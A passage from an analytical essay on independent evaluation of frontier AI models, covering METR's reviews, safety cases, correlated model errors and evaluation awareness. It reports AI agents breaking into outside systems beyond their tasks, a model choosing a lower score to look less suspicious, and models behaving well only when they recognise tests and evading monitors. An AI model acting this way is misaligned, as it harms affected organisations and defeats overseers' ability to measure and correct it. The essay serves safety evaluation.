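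METR is unusually candid about the report's limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew. Missing answers in a firearms study create the same problem. The companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the details highly relevant to the risk. Partly because it needs good relations with the companies, METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

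Still, outside reviewers can disagree in public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case about the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a staff survey that Anthropic cited was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. In another review, METR (2026) read the full text of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the passages the company had removed from the public version. This is a sensible compromise when a developer has real secrets to protect, because readers learn from an outside reviewer whether the missing passages matter.

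### Six days at OpenAI

Investigating an incident requires more access than testing a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers 7 to 13 July, though the agents had been active before then. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also had too little time to read the logs themselves, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read them, and that model had played a minor part in the incident.

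METR's own list of what investigators need is much longer. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it includes running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

When Representative Greg Casar later asked OpenAI for the incident logs, the company cited the investigation. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. An outside report is useful, but checking it requires the data. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony.

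### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require outside evaluators. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Fortune (2026) reports that some people interpret the Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors. Fortune also describes the assessment for high-risk uses, such as deciding on loans, as "external", but the Act lets most developers of such systems do it themselves.

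California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to disclose to what extent they involved outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it involved none.

### Public chats instead of private logs

Anyone with access to a model can test it without permission by replaying public conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll did with models from four developers. To measure how much accuracy is lost by using public data, Williams and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's private logs with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of a chatbot. They then compared the resulting forecasts with the rates that OpenAI measured in real use.

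Forecasts from public chats were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from private logs. If the forecast were 20 cases per 100,000 replies, an average error would put the measured rate at about 8 or 49 with public chats, and at about 11 or 35 with private logs. Forecasts from public chats are clearly worse, but they could still be used to detect a tenfold increase in some kind of misbehaviour.

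An outsider would probably do less well than OpenAI did in this trial. Developers often hide a model's full written reasoning from ordinary users, so an outside grader may see only the answer and could miss deception the reasoning would have revealed. Public chats also contain few of the long agent tasks that now pose much of the risk. And like Sheahan and Carroll, an outsider would have no private logs to check the forecasts against.

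### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who answer their questions. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak, one of the main contributors to the work on deployment simulation, had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the incident.

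OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

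The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she said it had allowed her to do for recruiting. She had later asked for the access to be removed, but nobody removed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

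The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI punished people for cooperating with an evaluator. The episode does show that the arrangement is fragile, because the company being evaluated employs the people who supply the evaluator's information, sets the rules on what they may share and decides whether they have broken them. Even if OpenAI's decision was justified, an employee who can't tell which conversations with METR are safe has a reason to share less.

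The cooperation continued in some form. On 22 October, METR's *Updates* announced a report on a three-week effort in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new weaknesses. The announcement doesn't say when they did the work, so the work may have taken place before the dismissals.

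## How far the forensic approach carries over to frontier models

Even an outside evaluator with full access and no stake in the result would be using methods designed for people. Researchers who test fingerprint examiners can assume that different examiners mostly make different mistakes, that their answers are easy to mark, and that none of them is trying to deceive the researchers. Frontier models are easier to test than people in some ways, but these assumptions don't hold for them, and running more tests can't fix some of the resulting problems.

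### Running the same case a thousand times

Fingerprint researchers waited months before showing examiners the same prints again, so that the examiners would be less likely to remember them. A language model has no memory of earlier trials unless someone provides it, so a tester can run the same case a thousand times in an afternoon. The tester can also change one word and run the case again. Unlike a firearms examiner, a model can be copied, so the tester can train a copy to have a known fault and see whether auditors find it.

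*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that asking a model the same questions repeatedly can produce a lot of data that is easy to misread. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put exam questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times per question, and collected 265,000 answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, an average of 89 percent of the largest model's answers to a question agreed, but the most common answer was wrong 52 percent of the time. When at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, it was still wrong 48 percent of the time, so strong agreement was hardly any evidence that the model was right.

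These models are old, and newer ones may give consistent answers for better reasons, but repeated runs of any model measure its repeatability, not its accuracy.

### Why a second copy is a weak second opinion

When one fingerprint examiner checks another's work, the second examiner has a good chance of catching a false match, since no second examiner repeated one in the large studies. (The check is weaker for wrong exclusions. Other examiners repeated 15 percent of those in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025).)

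Two copies of a model have identical parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1 case in 100 wrong, and always the same cases. A second copy used as a checker would get those cases wrong too, which is no better than having no check. If the checker were a different system with the same error rate but independent mistakes, both would be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000.

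Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, which covered 349 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 71 models, the corresponding figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

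*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right on 99.6 percent.

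Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models. People who write exam questions try to make the wrong options tempting, and an error in the answer key makes models that answer correctly appear to share a mistake. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for the first problem by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong option. They scored 703 pairs of models on ten sets of questions, where 0 meant a pair shared no more errors than expected by chance and 1 meant it shared as many as possible. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by checking how much better a compression program could shrink two models' texts together than separately. The average score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar.

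A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore probably choose a model that writes very differently, but the two models are still likely to share some errors. These studies used exam questions, so they don't show whether models from different companies share lapses in honesty.

Shared errors can also distort test results when one model marks another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a marker accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

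A second copy can still be useful if it has a different job, such as comparing the first copy's report with a tool log. A prompt that misled the first copy may then have no effect on the second. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) similarly says that using agents that rarely misbehave to supervise other agents works "provided we expect their alignment failures to be independent".

### Answers that nobody listed in advance

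A fingerprint examiner who has judged a print usable can give only three answers: identification, exclusion or inconclusive. A frontier model can produce any text, and an agent can take any sequence of actions that its tools allow. So testers have to decide what counts as a failure, and the measured failure rate leaves out any kind they didn't think of.

The UK AI Security Institute met this problem when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A score that recorded only whether the model retrieved the data would have missed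 this completely. (The 9 runs don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the model had a hacking task and its usual safeguards were off.)

Developers can get some of the simplicity of a fingerprint test by asking a narrower question, such as whether an assistant's reports match its tool log. If a model's only job were to label a medical scan "refer", "do not refer" or "unclear", researchers could use the forensic black-box study with hardly any changes. The forensic approach therefore works best for models that do one limited job, but developers sell frontier models largely for their ability to do a very wide range of tasks.

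### A test subject with something to gain

Proficiency tests are meant to find examiners who lack skill, and blind tests can also find those who are careless when they think they aren't being tested. Neither would catch an examiner who does honest work in a thousand cases and lies in the one where somebody has offered a bribe. Forensic scientists don't expect validation studies to solve that problem.

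AI developers may have to allow for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. If a model had an aim that its developer would want to remove, it would have a reason to look safe in tests, because a bad result could lead to retraining. Its behaviour in tests would then not be a fair sample of its behaviour in use, and every confidence bound calculated from those tests assumes that it is.

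Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *u* of cases when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose also that it recognises a share *r* of the test cases and behaves perfectly in all of those. It then misbehaves in only (1 − *r*)*u* of the test cases, so after *n* cases without a failure the upper bound is

*u* ≈ 3/[(1 − *r*)*n*]

If the model recognises 99 percent of the tests as tests, 300,000 clean cases support a bound of only 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 100,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests supports any bound. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of the situations where the model would misbehave. A model that was waiting for a valuable opportunity might also behave well in a test it mistook for a routine chat.

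Nobody has shown that a released frontier model has a lasting hidden aim of this kind, but models have displayed some of the skills such an aim would require. In one test of research ability, Claude Mythos Preview had several submissions that all scored unfairly well. Anthropic reports that the model deliberately chose one with a lower score to look less suspicious.

A deceptive model could also try to misbehave so rarely that testers would probably miss it. Anthropic tested this ability by asking models to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Two earlier Claude models could do it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, and Mythos Preview was worse at it. In more realistic settings, without such a source or a suggested method, none of the models could do it. This is somewhat reassuring, though a deceptive model would have a reason to do badly on this test.

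On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic says that how much an audit failure matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. The second question may have no answer for some tasks because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, they exist only as tests and there is no real use to compare them with.

### When one failure outweighs the successes

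Even a fair sample may say little about whether a system is worth using if its failures are very expensive. Suppose that each success is worth *b* and each failure costs *c*. The successes outweigh the failures only if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc*, which means that the failure rate has to satisfy

*p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*)

A fingerprint examiner's mistake can be disastrous, but it affects only one case. If a successful conversation with a frontier model is worth $1 and a failure costs $10 billion, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 10 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 billion conversations without a failure, or about eight years at 10 million a day.

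A very low average can also be almost meaningless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

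Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, since the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed the flagged transcripts, and it may have had some of the same blind spots as the models it was checking. The search found the four known cases again, but finding four out of four is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 47 percent.

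Anthropic gave a few serious failures more weight than the enormous number of uneventful runs. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

In industries where failures can kill people, engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and car makers and hospitals have used it since.

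Anthropic published an argument of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It concerned the risk that the model would sabotage something in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe, a risk Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible". Four general claims supported this conclusion:

1. Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous aims.
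2. Anthropic's tests, monitoring and interpretability work found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such aims from this assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 can't reason secretly or carry out complex long-term plans well enough to do ambitious harm under the company's monitoring.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the report's overall conclusion and three of its claims, but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its aims. METR expected that models could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of mild misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment had missed. Finding no evidence of dangerous aims means much less if the model may be able to hide them. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major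 incident. A developer doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

The same gap makes it dangerous to multiply error probabilities. Suppose that an audit, a set of honeypots and a monitoring program each miss 20 percent of dangerous models that make no effort to hide. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss such a model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose that 10 percent of dangerous models can tell when someone is checking and behave well whenever that happens. All three methods miss every one of those, so the chance that they all miss a dangerous model is

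0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 10.7 percent

which is 13 times higher. Adding a fourth or a fortieth test with the same weakness could never bring the chance below 10 percent.

Anthropic's later report on Mythos Preview contains a real example of such a dependence. For the model to do serious harm, it must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic assesses these two risks separately, using evidence that it calls "often independent". If each had a probability of 1 in 100, multiplying them would give 1 in 10,000. But both assessments draw on the same tests of how well the model can act covertly. Suppose that there is a 5 percent chance that those tests are badly misleading, and that in this case each probability is really 1 in 2. The combined risk is then about 1 in 79. (All these probabilities are invented. The report gives its conclusion in words,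 as "very low, but higher than for previous models".)

Anthropic is open about how much its argument depends on models' covert abilities being weak. The first claim about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation is that these might be stronger than the company believes. METR also reviewed that part of the report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its argument is coherent, but have to take much of the evidence on trust.

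Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. In AI safety cases, developers mostly argue after training that testers found nothing bad enough to prevent a release. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the argument before training and continue it until the system goes out of use. For example, developers could record how their choice of training data limits a model's knowledge of weapons.

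This is good advice, but it can't fully close the gap. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and modern AI systems have none of these. An engineer can calculate how a thicker spar affects the load a wing will bear, but nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data affects the chance that a model will deceive its developers. AI safety cases therefore have to rely much more on tests.

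### Three claims before a release

Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant and wants to claim that it misreports its tool use in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations, cannot break into a well-defended computer network, and does not strategically deceive its developer.

To support the first claim, the developer replays 500,000 recent conversations with the new model and confirms 2 failures, using a grader that catches 90 percent of planted ones. The upper bound on the failure rate in the replay is 6.30/(0.9 × 500,000), or about 1 in 71,000, which is too high to support the claim. The rate in real use may be even higher. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates they later measured, though the worst was off by a factor of 21. Allowing for a factor of 5 raises the bound to about 1 in 14,000, or 700 failures a day at 10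 million conversations a day.

The developer can publish this weaker claim, or add software that checks each report against the log before the user sees it. In either case, the evidence doesn't cover new uses that people adopt because the assistant is better than the old one.

For the second claim, the developer hires specialists to help the model break into a test network, and all 20 of their attempts fail. The upper bound on the success rate, with those people, tools and working time, is 14 percent. This is not very reassuring, because at that rate an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once. More failed attempts by the specialists would lower the bound, but it would still apply only to attackers no more skilful than they are.

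A test can also be too easy to establish a limit. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research, and judged that it probably could not carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably by itself. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These judgements are informed, but they have no measured error rate. The safest course for the developer is to restrict and monitor the assistant as strictly as if it could break into networks.

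The claim about deception has the weakest support. As calculated earlier, if auditors who find 80 percent of planted faults find nothing, the chance of a hidden fault falls from 10 percent to 2.2 percent. But if a truly deceptive model would recognise and evade half of the audits that would otherwise expose it, the sensitivity is only 40 percent, and the chance falls only to 6.3 percent. The developer cannot measure what share of audits such a model would evade.

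Anthropic's main answer to this problem is that a model that can't keep secrets couldn't maintain a deception for long. One set of tests required models to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, up from almost zero for earlier models. It also couldn't reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. These tests provide better evidence than a count of good behaviour because they measure what the model can do.

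The argument is partly circular, however, because a model that was good at deceiving its testers could fail the secrecy tests on purpose. Anthropic accepts that it can't rule this out, but considers it unlikely, partly because the scores on the side tasks changed plausibly from one model to the next. A model would have needed unusual skill to imitate that trend. So the developer can honestly say that it looked for deception and found none, and that the assistant seems bad at keeping secrets, but neither statement bounds the probability that the assistant is deceptive.

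Whether this is enough depends on what the assistant will be used for. The developer could reasonably release it to answer questions and book travel, with software checking its reports, but refuse to let it run the company's own safety monitoring, where a hidden aim could do the most damage.

### Would looking inside fill the gap?

A model's internal workings might reveal whether it is deceptive when its behaviour can't. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for something like a brain scan for models, which could reveal a tendency to deceive even if the model behaved well. Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027.

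Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that the available methods capture only part of what a network computes and introduce errors, so a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. In his view, no known method of examining a model's behaviour or internal workings can give high confidence that an advanced model is safe. He still recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

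They agree that testing behaviour is not enough but disagree about how complete interpretability can become. A partial method may find deception in some models, but to show that a model has none, researchers need a method that would rarely miss it.

Results since then show that internal readings can reveal things a model doesn't write. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal values in words. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that these descriptions showed signs that a model recognised it was being tested in about 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems described earlier, and in 16 percent of cases in a test involving destructive coding. Such signs appeared in under 1 percent of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

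Anthropic has also tried to find out whether recognising a test affects what a model does. For Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made in 43 percent of automated audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. These figures are from Anthropic's safety report, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is sound, because nobody can correct the audit's results for test awareness without such an estimate.

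None of these results amounts to detecting a deceptive aim, and the evidence so far seems closer to Nanda's more modest view, though Amodei's target date has not arrived. When researchers trained a model to print a sign whenever it believed it was in a test, the best method of predicting the sign from the model's internal activations worked well on some prompts but hardly better than guessing on others. In the AuditBench experiment, the investigator was less likely to find the hidden behaviour when given a tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty.

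An interpretability tool also needs its own black-box study before anyone can rely on it, and the study should include models unlike those used to develop the tool.

Even an unreliable tool could be valuable if it failed for different reasons from the other tests. In the earlier example, the audit, the honeypots and the monitoring program together missed 10.7 percent of dangerous models, nearly all of which behaved well whenever someone was checking. A tool that caught half of these missed models would cut the figure to about 5.4 percent. Adding more tests with the same weakness could not achieve this, however many were added. No one knows whether any existing tool would catch half, because the only deceptive models available to test it on are ones that researchers made.
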